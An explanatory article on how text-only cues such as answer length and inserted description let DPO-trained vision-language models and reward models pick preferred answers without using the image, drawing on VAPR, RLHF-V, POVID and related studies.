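# Text-only cues and off-policy answers in vision-language preference data

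## What is a vision-language preference pair, and what counts as a text-only cue?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes a text answer. Developers typically build one by joining a pretrained image encoder to a large language model, then training the combination on images with matching questions and answers. Such models often hallucinate, meaning that they make statements the image does not support. A common way to reduce hallucination is to train the model on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of an image, a question about it, and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training shifts the model towards the chosen answer.

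*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a photograph shows four planes and the question asks how many are visible. The chosen answer is "There are four planes visible in the image." The paper shows three possible rejected answers. The first changes only the number, to six. The second changes the number to seven and adds a description of the bright white trail behind each plane. The third, "Five planes can be seen in the image," gives the wrong number and also rewords the sentence.

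All three rejected answers give the wrong number of planes, but only the first pair requires a reader to count them. In the other two, the rejected answer also differs from the chosen one in a way that a reader can see without the photograph. One such pair does no harm, but if the rejected answer carries extra description in most pairs of a dataset, extra description becomes a text-only cue. A text-only cue is a feature of the answers' wording that predicts which one is chosen and is visible without the image. A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on because it works on the training data, even though the training was meant to teach something else. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, call text-only shortcuts "unimodal spurious correlations". They identify a shortcut of this kind by its success on data from the same source as the training set and its failure on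 data built in another way.

Answer length can cause that failure. Li and colleagues compared three public sets of preference pairs and found that the chosen answer was the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. A model that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would be wrong on about two thirds of the pairs in RLHF-V.

Not every difference in wording is a cue. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

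$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people prefer, such as being accurate. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, such as certain words appearing more often in chosen answers. $Y_n$ is random variation in how the same thing is worded, which makes learning slower and means it needs more data, but does not bias the model. The recast sentence about the planes is a cue ($Y_s$) if rejected answers tend to have that form, and noise ($Y_n$) if the form is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Cues can also come from content. If a rejected answer mentions a purple banana, anyone who knows about bananas can spot it without seeing the image.

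### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

Most work on these pairs uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It replaces a longer procedure in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences and then run reinforcement learning against it.

Both procedures start from the same goal. The model in training, or policy, should earn high reward without drifting far from a frozen copy of itself from before preference training, the reference model. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. For any reward function $r$ this problem has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that around expresses the reward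 in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,m,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,m)} + \beta \log Z(x,m)$$

The rescaling term $Z$ depends on the question and the image but not on the answer, so it drops out when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The first term is the implicit reward. DPO then borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons, under which the probability that the chosen answer wins is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the loss, written here for image and text together:

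$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x,m)}$$

- $x$ is the question, $m$ the image, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of those two answers; the subscript $k$ stands for either $w$ or $l$.
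- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. Each assigns an answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words).
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both rewards are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The rewards become roughly +0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The image is an input to all four probabilities, but the loss would fall by the same amount if the change had come from the wording alone.

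Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,m,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{I}\big[\,r(x,m,y_w) > r(x,m,y_l)\,\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so guessing scores 50%. Li and colleagues use this measure for standalone reward models, and Wadhawan and colleagues plot the DPO version over the course of training. High accuracy is easy to overinterpret, because a model can reach 100% by spotting a text-only cue in every pair. Also, the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so a chosen answer can have the higher implicit reward while remaining far less probable than the rejected one. For example, if training doubles an answer's probability from one in a billion, the model will still practically never write it.

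### Two meanings of "on-policy"

The terms on-policy and off-policy describe how probable an answer was to begin with, and the literature uses them in two ways.

In reinforcement learning, an on-policy answer is one sampled from the current policy. Once an update changes the policy, the answer is strictly off-policy. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so almost no DPO data stays on-policy for long. The original recipe from Rafailov and colleagues samples both answers from the reference model, so they are on-policy only at the first step. Rafailov and colleagues also expected people to reuse public datasets produced by other models. For that case, they suggested first training the reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch.

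Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, state the strict meaning and then adopt a looser one. They count an answer as on-policy if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,m) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. Their justification is that fine-tuning does not move a model's sampling probabilities very much. Who wrote the answer no longer matters under this definition. An answer from a dataset counts as on-policy, on their account, if the model saw it during earlier supervised training, even though the model never produced it.

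A threshold on the probability of a whole answer is awkward to apply literally. If a model gives each token of a 100-token description a probability of 0.8, the whole description has a probability of about two in ten billion. A short wrong answer from another source could easily have a higher probability. In practice, researchers treat the looser sense of "on-policy" as a matter of degree. For example, Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, write of keeping pairs "close to the policy's response distribution". Papers switch between the two senses with little warning, so a claim that on-policy data works better may concern answers the model wrote or answers it might plausibly have written.

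### Who writes the answers

There are four common recipes for making pairs, and they differ mainly in who writes each side.

One way to make a preference pair is to add errors to a correct answer. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) built POVID this way in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a public training set, and kept its answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, wrote the rejected versions by inserting plausible mistakes: objects that tend to appear together, wrong relations between objects, and wrong attributes such as colour. For a picture of two men in a small boat with a television on board, GPT-4V added fishing poles and mentioned them three times. Li and colleagues found that these insertions often add description irrelevant to the question, so irrelevant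 description becomes a sign of the rejected answer. Wadhawan and colleagues use the same method but instruct the editor to preserve length and style.

The reverse approach is to let the model answer and then correct its mistakes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had a model describe images and gave the descriptions to GPT-4 along with detailed human annotations of each image. GPT-4's corrected text became the chosen answer and the model's own text the rejected one. They noticed that the two answers then differed in style and that DPO might learn the style, so they had GPT-4 rewrite both. That deals with the authorship cue, but it means that the model being trained wrote neither answer.

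For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had human annotators correct only the faulty segments of each answer, on average 2.65 segments in about 64 words. This leaves little room for a change of style. Li and colleagues found that the chosen answer is still the longer one in two thirds of pairs, so corrections seem to add words more often than they remove them. The original answers came from a model called Muffin, so any other model trained on RLHF-V learns from pairs in which it wrote neither answer.

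A third approach has the model write both answers. In *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model answers the same question about the same image several times, with identical settings but different random seeds. A second model splits each answer into single claims and checks each one, and the answer with fewer wrong claims becomes the chosen one. The two answers should therefore be similar in style. The selection can still leave a length cue, because an answer that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average length difference was under one word.

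Wadhawan and colleagues report an average gap of 15 tokens for the same dataset. This is consistent with a mean difference near zero, because the chosen answer is longer in 45% of pairs, by 17 tokens on average, and shorter in 55%, by 14. Always picking the shorter answer would be right 55% of the time, so length is a weak cue.

Ranking offers less protection when the candidate answers come from different models, as they do in VLFeedback. A pool of models wrote the answers and GPT-4V scored them, so a preference for one model's answers can turn into a preference for its writing style.

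The last recipe sets a dataset's answer against the model's own. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, took chosen answers from three public datasets. For many of the rejected ones they let the model answer with noise added to its image features, so that it fell back on what usually goes with what. About a third of their source examples are captions by GPT-4V. In those pairs one model wrote the chosen answer and a different, weaker one wrote the rejected answer, and every habit that distinguishes the two is available as a cue. (Pi and colleagues also used the first recipe, with instructions to keep the inserted errors common in reality, which should help against the purple-banana problem.)

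| Recipe | Example | Author of chosen answer | Author of rejected answer | Cue this could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert errors into a reference answer | Zhou and colleagues | The dataset's author | GPT-4V, editing the chosen answer | Added description |
| Correct the model's own answer | Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4, editing the rejected answer | The model in training | The corrector's style, unless both sides are rewritten |
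| Rank several samples | Yu and colleagues, RLAIF-V | The model in training | The model in training | Brevity, if cautious answers win |
| Prefer a dataset answer over the model's own | Pi and colleagues | The dataset's author, often GPT-4V | The model in training, with a degraded image | Any habit of the chosen answer's author |

Yu and colleagues point out in RLHF-V that ChatGPT or GPT-4 worked from text annotations of images to generate most of the datasets that developers use to teach vision-language models to follow instructions.

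### How researchers measure the result

Papers in this literature often use two benchmarks, AMBER and Object HalBench. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) provides 1,004 images with a list of the objects in each. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's descriptions that mention at least one absent object, and its coverage is the share of the listed objects that a description mentions. Object HalBench also checks image descriptions against object labels. Its response-level rate is the share of descriptions that contain a hallucinated object, and its mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated.

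A hallucination rate means little without a coverage score, since a model can lower the rate by describing less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods for reducing hallucination and found a correlation of 0.70 between AMBER's hallucination rate and coverage on one model. Those methods change how a model generates answers and involve no preference training, so the figure does not transfer directly to DPO, but a model trained with DPO can also improve its score by describing less. Object HalBench results usually don't include a measure like coverage, which makes a low score there harder to interpret.

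The usual test model is LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 36.4% and coverage of 51.0% for it. Nam and Jeong still used it in 2026 because it allows direct comparison with earlier methods. Comparisons across papers are approximate, though, since the unmodified 7-billion-parameter version has a response-level hallucination rate of 54.5% on Object HalBench in RLAIF-V and 51.3% in Nam and Jeong's tests. LLaVA-1.5 also invents objects in about a third of its descriptions, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the much stronger models of 2026 may not show gains of the same size.

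## How does preference training come to reward a cue that needs no image?

DPO lowers its loss by widening the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Training often widens the margin through wording alone, and how the margin builds up from single tokens helps explain why.

### The margin is a sum over tokens

The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the margin this way for text-only pairs. The same expression holds with an image $m$ as an extra input:

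$$\Delta = \beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L_w} d_t^{\,w} - \sum_{t=1}^{L_l} d_t^{\,l}\Big], \qquad d_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,m,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x,m,y_{<t})}$$

Here $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, and the prefix $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The term $d_t$ measures how far training has moved the log-probability of that token. The same constant $\beta$ multiplies $d_t$ for every token. In "There are four planes visible in the image," only "four" depends on counting the planes, but it has the same coefficient as "the".

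Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the loss's gradient. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 as the margin grows, and rises towards 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. This weighting is mostly helpful, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model could degenerate. But the weight depends only on the total margin, so a pair that the model already separates by style has almost no further influence, even if the model has learned nothing from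 its image.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, let $\beta$ be 0.1 and suppose that each answer contains 100 tokens of recognisable style. Suppose also that training has raised the log-probability of each of these tokens by 0.2 nats (natural-log units) in the chosen answer and lowered it by 0.2 nats in the rejected one. The change to any one token is small, since a rise of 0.2 nats takes a probability of 50% to 61%. But the changes add up to 20 nats in each answer, so the margin is 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 4, and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.018.

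Now take a pair that differs in one word, "four" against "six", and suppose training has raised the log-probability of "four" by 2 nats and lowered that of "six" by 2 nats. The probability of "four" is now more than seven times what it was, but the margin is only 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, and the weight is still 0.40.

| Illustration | Tokens moved in each answer | Shift per token | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
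| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Style only | 100 | 0.2 nats | 4 | 0.018 |
| One visual word | 1 | 2 nats | 0.4 | 0.40 |

Many real pairs contain both kinds of difference. Saini and colleagues split the margin into $k$ and $h$ and point out that both share the weight $\sigma(-k-h)$. If $k$ comes from the visual word and $h$ from the style, a style margin of 4 cuts the weight on the visual word to about 1/28 of its initial value.

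The algebra holds for any split, but Saini and colleagues used theirs for a different purpose, so their experiments don't test this case. Their $h$ covers very frequent tokens such as "the" and commas, which carry little information about the label. A reward model given only those tokens agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time, compared with 67.8% for full answers.

The example also leaves out the upper limit on a token's log-probability. If a token has a probability of 90%, its log-probability can rise by only about 0.1 nats, but it can fall without limit. In fluent, predictable text, much of a large style margin must therefore come from making the rejected answer less probable.

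### Shared words cancel only up to the first difference

Words common to both answers drop out of the margin only if they come before the answers diverge. *TAB-PO* (2026) explains that these tokens have identical prefixes, so their gradients are equal and cancel exactly. Shared words after the first difference have different prefixes, so their gradients need not cancel, and the margin can include more than the informative words.

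The answers "There are four planes visible in the image" and "There are six planes visible in the image" both begin with "There are", which has the same probability in each and so cancels. "Planes visible in the image" follows "four" in one answer and "six" in the other, so the model can assign those words different probabilities, and training can shift them by different amounts. If the rejected answer is instead "Five planes can be seen in the image", the two answers differ from the first word and nothing cancels.

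*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes a simplified model of two answers that differ at a single token. After one DPO step, the chosen answer's tokens before the differing token keep their probabilities. The longer the shared text after the differing token, the more the log-probability of the whole chosen answer falls. So an answer with a small error near the beginning can still have dozens of tokens in the sum. But a small edit removes the consistent difference in style that would let training shift all those tokens in the same useful direction.

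At the extreme, the two answers are identical, as Wadhawan and colleagues found in 20% of the pairs they built with SIMA, a method in which the model writes and judges both answers. Every token in such a pair cancels, so the pair contributes no gradient, even though its weight stays at 0.5 throughout training.

### How much a cue leaves for the image

The worked example assumed that style separates the pair almost perfectly. Most single cues are weaker than that. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for the strength of a yes-or-no feature of the wording, such as the use of bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers that have the feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when it doesn't separate the answers, will be right with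 probability

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones have the feature, the guess is right 75% of the time. Curci and colleagues prove the formula for answers that two models write independently, but it doesn't require independence. The probability that only the chosen answer has the feature, minus the probability that only the rejected answer has it, always equals $p_c - p_r$. The formula therefore also covers pairs in which an editor made one answer from the other.

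A cue can also exist without showing up in a dataset-wide count. Suppose chosen answers are longer for requests to describe an image and shorter for counting questions. The two patterns may cancel in the average, but the model's input includes the question, so it can learn opposite rules for the two types. Curci and colleagues make this point about mathematics and coding prompts. The same is true of RLAIF-V, where an average length difference of under one word does not rule out a length cue within each type of question.

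Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the best possible guess from the question and the two answers alone is right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so seeing the image can raise it by at most $1-a$. The lowest accuracy that Li and colleagues measured for text-only models on three public datasets was roughly 85%. If $a$ is 85%, the image can add at most 15 percentage points.

A similar limit applies to the loss. An ideal text-only predictor would still have some loss, equal to its remaining uncertainty about the label, and the image can remove at most that much. For $a$ = 95% the remainder is at most 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. It is only 0.07 if the wording determines the label in nine pairs out of ten and gives no hint about the tenth. Both limits restrict how much training can gain from the image once the model has the cue, but the model need not ignore the image, since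 it could rely on either source when both point to the same answer.

The same quantity determines the weights. Imagine that training has fitted a single cue and nothing else, so that the margin is $+\Delta$ when the cue is right and $-\Delta$ when it is wrong. The loss is lowest where

$$\sigma(\Delta) = a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Pairs that the cue gets right then have a weight of $1-a$, and pairs that it gets wrong have a weight of $a$.

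| Share of pairs the cue gets right | Margin from the cue | Weight where the cue is right | Average weight over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 68% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

In RLHF-V, length is a cue that is right about 68% of the time. In this simple model it lowers the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.44, so length alone should do little to reduce what the model learns from the image. The margin of 4 in the worked example requires a cue that is right about 98% of the time. Such a cue is more likely to be a combination of small habits of wording. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that text-only models remain accurate after balancing for length.

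The table also shows that the model can still learn about the image from the pairs the cue gets wrong. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the other 5% of pairs each keep a weight of 0.95. Each of these pairs strongly influences training, but there are few of them.

### Why training picks up the wording first

The same reasoning works in reverse. If the model learned the visual difference first, the visual margin would lower the weight and leave little pressure to learn the style. The argument therefore depends on style being easier to learn than the visual difference, which is plausible but less well established than the algebra.

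One reason to expect preference training to reward a text-only cue is that a single change in style helps on most pairs. If chosen answers tend to be plain, making the model plainer widens the margin between chosen and rejected answers on thousands of images at once. Making "four" more probable helps only with pictures of four things and hurts with pictures of three, so the model has to get better at counting to gain from the visual difference across the dataset.

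Another reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that relevant information is harder to extract from an image than from a sentence, because an image contains far more fine detail, including shapes, textures and backgrounds. They tested this on reward models by letting the model split each image into more sub-images, which makes small details easier to read. Accuracy did not change on pairs from the training dataset but generally rose on the other datasets, except for models trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well. The gains were small, and going from 6 to 12 sub-images barely reduced the models' dependence on text. The result fits their explanation, but finer images also give a model more information, so the test does not isolate the order of learning.

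Research on shortcut learning supports the general pattern. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses classifiers trained with cross-entropy. DPO uses the same loss but applies it to the margin instead of a classifier's output. When a network learns one feature quickly, the examples containing that feature soon produce little gradient, and the network may never learn the other features. In a small demonstration, a network was trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the classes were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not help. The paper's theorem covers two features in a linearised network, which is much simpler than a pretrained vision-language model.

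*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) is closer to the vision-language case because it studies networks that receive two kinds of input. Across several tasks, many of the trained networks relied on one input and neglected the other.

Li and colleagues also point to an older precedent from 2018 and 2019, when visual question answering models learned to answer from the question alone because certain questions usually had the same answer. The shortcut there was a guess about the world, such as that a banana is yellow, whereas with preference pairs it can be a guess about how someone built the dataset, which is less useful outside that dataset.

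There is less direct evidence for preference training on images. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that multimodal preference training overfits to easy pairs. Wadhawan and colleagues found that reward accuracy quickly reached 100% on POVID but rose gradually on their own minimal-edit pairs. Both results would be expected if models learn from wording first, though a pair can also be easy because its visual error is obvious.

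### A change of style and a loss of visual learning

A reward model that has learned a text-only cue gives bad scores. With DPO, the cue also changes how the model writes, because the implicit reward is built from the policy's own probabilities. Raising the reward for a style makes the policy more likely to produce it. The policy also learns less about the image because the pairs carry less weight in training. The change of style is easy to see in the model's answers, but detecting the missing visual learning requires a comparison with a model trained on better pairs.

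In text-only preference training, a weak cue such as answer length can have a large effect on style. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one for dialogue and one for summarisation. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue set, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarisation set. After DPO, the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

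Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but that length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers written by the trained policy. A check on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore not have revealed the problem.

In the same experiments, ordinary DPO on the dialogue data almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The model's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at that point. A second run with a penalty on length kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learned length quickly and failed to learn subtler qualities. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which makes the higher win rate of the shorter answers more convincing.

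The sum over tokens may itself add to the length problem. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a longer chosen answer contributes more terms and so gets an inflated reward. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before DPO, 51.0 after DPO on the "longer" subset, and 40.6 after DPO on the "shorter" one. When they counted equal numbers of tokens from both answers, training on the "shorter" subset gave 49.7.

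The collapse shows how much length can matter when it distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one in every pair. Lu and colleagues also say that pairs with long chosen answers contribute more to the updates. This is true at the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight, but a pair's weight falls as its margin grows, so the difference in contribution should shrink later.

DPO lengthens answers more in some models than in others. Lu and colleagues saw the average answer grow from 262 to 372 tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model, but it stayed at about 420 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10–40% shorter after a correction for length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO shows length shortcuts at higher training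 budgets.

Correcting for length does not remove the other cues. Curci and colleagues divided each answer's reward by its length and still found poor results when the same two models wrote every pair. They started from a text dataset in which a language model had ranked answers from many models. They replaced the answers so that a larger model always wrote the chosen one and a smaller model from the same family always wrote the rejected one. Training on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the replacement pairs lowered it by 0.1, even though the larger models wrote the better answers.

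Training on fixed pairs also produced higher margins and reward accuracies than training on the original data, so the model separated the answers well without becoming more capable. The original data benefited from a judge as well as more variety, but adding more models without a judge closed part of the gap for most of the models tested. Pi and colleagues used the same arrangement when they set a GPT-4V caption against the model's own answer.

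## How often can the chosen answer be picked from the text alone?

On three public datasets of preference pairs, a model that never receives the image can pick the chosen answer in 85% to 99.5% of pairs. Li and colleagues obtained these figures by training reward models with and without images. A stronger text-only model might do better, so apart from sampling error, each figure is a lower bound on $a$, the accuracy of the best possible guess from the question and the two answers.

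### Reward models with the images removed

Li and colleagues took InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and replaced its next-token output layer with one that gives each answer a single score. They then trained the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, using the same loss that DPO applies to implicit rewards. The training sets had 79,258 questions from VLFeedback, with four answers each, and 16,336 from POVID and 5,265 from RLHF-V, with two answers each. The test sets had 1,000 questions for VLFeedback and 400 for each of the others, and shared no images with the matching training sets.

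| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

Including images throughout raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on VLFeedback, 0.5 on POVID and 1.5 on RLHF-V. With 400 test pairs each, the gains on POVID and RLHF-V amount to two and six pairs, too few to show that images helped on either dataset.

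A model trained with images could still rely on them even where the text is sufficient. When images were removed from such models only at test time, accuracy fell by 4.6 points on VLFeedback, 1.2 on POVID and 2.7 on RLHF-V. The models had therefore learned to pick answers mostly from the wording, despite having images throughout training. The drop may even overstate how much they used the images, since an input with no image is unfamiliar to them and that alone could lower accuracy.

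### Accuracy on other datasets

High text-only accuracy doesn't show that a cue is a shortcut, since a sound rule would also score well. The difference should appear on data that someone built in another way. Li and colleagues tested each image-trained model on all three datasets:

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
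| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The text-only models also did well on their training dataset and poorly on the others. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID but did no better than chance on RLHF-V.

The amount of data explains little of this. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 questions, the resulting model still averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set. The model trained on RLHF-V, which has more than 3,000 questions, averaged 71.3%. Model size doesn't solve the problem either, as versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters also did badly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

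The model trained on VLFeedback scored 89.5% on POVID, the only good transfer result, but the reason is unclear. Length can't explain it, because the chosen answer is usually longer in VLFeedback and usually shorter in POVID. The model may have learned to check answers against images. But both datasets draw questions from the LLaVA instruction data, so POVID was also closer to the training data than the other test sets were. Repeated images are unlikely to be the main reason, since the model trained on 3,000 questions scored 90.3%.

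### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

A fall in accuracy on new data can have many causes, such as harder questions or annotators with different standards. Li and colleagues wanted to know how much of it coincides with the failure of text-only cues, and introduced a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). It takes two reward models that start from the same weights and train on the same dataset, $M$ with images and $M_t$ without. Both then judge a different dataset. The text-only model's results split that dataset into pairs it gets right and pairs it gets wrong, and SFD is the difference in the image-trained model's accuracy between the two groups:

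$$\mathrm{SFD} = \mathrm{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ right}) - \mathrm{Acc}(M \mid M_t \text{ wrong})$$

Suppose the text-only model gets 60 of 100 pairs right. If the image-trained model is right on 84% of those 60 pairs and on 44% of the other 40, its overall accuracy is 68% and its SFD is 40 points. If its mistakes were unrelated to the text-only model's mistakes, SFD would be about zero.

Across the six combinations of training and test data, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The image-trained models therefore tended to fail on the same pairs as models that had no image.

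Li and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts dominate the scores. This is probably right, but SFD is also affected by pairs that are hard for any model or have the wrong label, which both models will often miss for reasons unrelated to a cue. A useful control would split the pairs with a text-only model trained on a third dataset. If the gap stayed just as large, general difficulty would be a better explanation than a cue specific to the training data.

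### What the text-only models pick up

Length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy. A rule based on length alone would be right in about 60% to 69% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and the text-only models beat it by 18 to 31 percentage points. Li and colleagues also dropped test pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. Text-only accuracy fell only slightly, so the models must also have been using cues other than length.

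In POVID, Li and colleagues point to the irrelevant description that GPT-4V inserted along with its errors. A model can do well by penalising such description, whether or not it is true. When they slightly changed both answers in one POVID example, neither the image-trained model nor the text-only model gave the correct answer the higher score. This single example illustrates the cue but doesn't measure how much of the 99.5% depends on it. The transfer results are also consistent with this cue, because human corrections in RLHF-V often make an answer longer, and a model that penalises added description would misjudge these.

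Familiarity could be another cue in POVID. Its chosen answers come from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, and if the base model had been trained on them, it could recognise the unaltered text.

A cue learned from who wrote the text can do worse than guessing on other data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a small scoring layer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs where guessing scores about 50%. When they used it to pick the best of several captions, it chose ones with more hallucinations.

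### Shortcuts and real knowledge

A model can sometimes pick the chosen answer from the text alone for legitimate reasons. Most bananas are yellow, so a model that favors "yellow" over "purple" is using a fact about the world. Preference labels also reflect helpfulness, and a reader can often tell without the picture that an answer ignores the question. Text-only accuracy includes both this kind of knowledge and accidental cues from the way the dataset was built.

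The transfer results suggest that a good part of the text-only accuracy comes from accidental features of each dataset. A text-only model that had learned only general plausibility, such as that bananas are yellow, should have kept more of its accuracy on the other datasets. But even real knowledge leaves little for the image to add, because the limit on the image's contribution is the same whether the model picks the chosen answer by its plausibility or its style.

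RLHF-V is the most surprising case because its annotators corrected only the faulty segments, yet a text-only model trained on about 5,000 pairs can still pick the corrected version 85.5% of the time. Choosing by length alone is right 68% of the time. The rest could come from traces of human editing in model-written text, or from the habits of Muffin and the other models that wrote the original answers. If those models often invent people in the background, a text-only model can learn to reject answers that mention them. That rule is useful for judging the same models but less useful for judging one with other habits. Li and colleagues' measurements can't separate these explanations, but they show that careful human correction isn't enough to make the image necessary.

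A bigger gap in the argument is that Li and colleagues trained reward models, whereas most work on hallucination uses DPO. The limit on what the image can add still applies, because it depends on the pairs, not the training method. But that limit doesn't determine how quickly a DPO policy picks up the same cues, or how doing so affects its answers. Wadhawan and colleagues' DPO run on POVID also reached 100% reward accuracy, which is at least consistent with the reward-model result.

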